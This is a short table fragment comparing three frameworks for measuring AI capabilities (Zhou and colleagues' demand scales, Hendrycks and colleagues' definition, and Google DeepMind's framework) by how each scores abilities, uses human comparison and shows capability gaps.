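| Demand scales of Zhou and colleagues | Level of demand at 50% success | Yes, to write the rubrics | In principle, with suitable tasks | Visible if the scales cover the relevant abilities |
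| Definition by Hendrycks and colleagues | Up to ten points per ability | Yes, as the standard | Only on the abilities it can demonstrate | Visible in the profile but hidden in the total |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Rank among adults in each faculty | Yes, as the comparison group | In principle, with suitable tasks | Visible, except above the best people |
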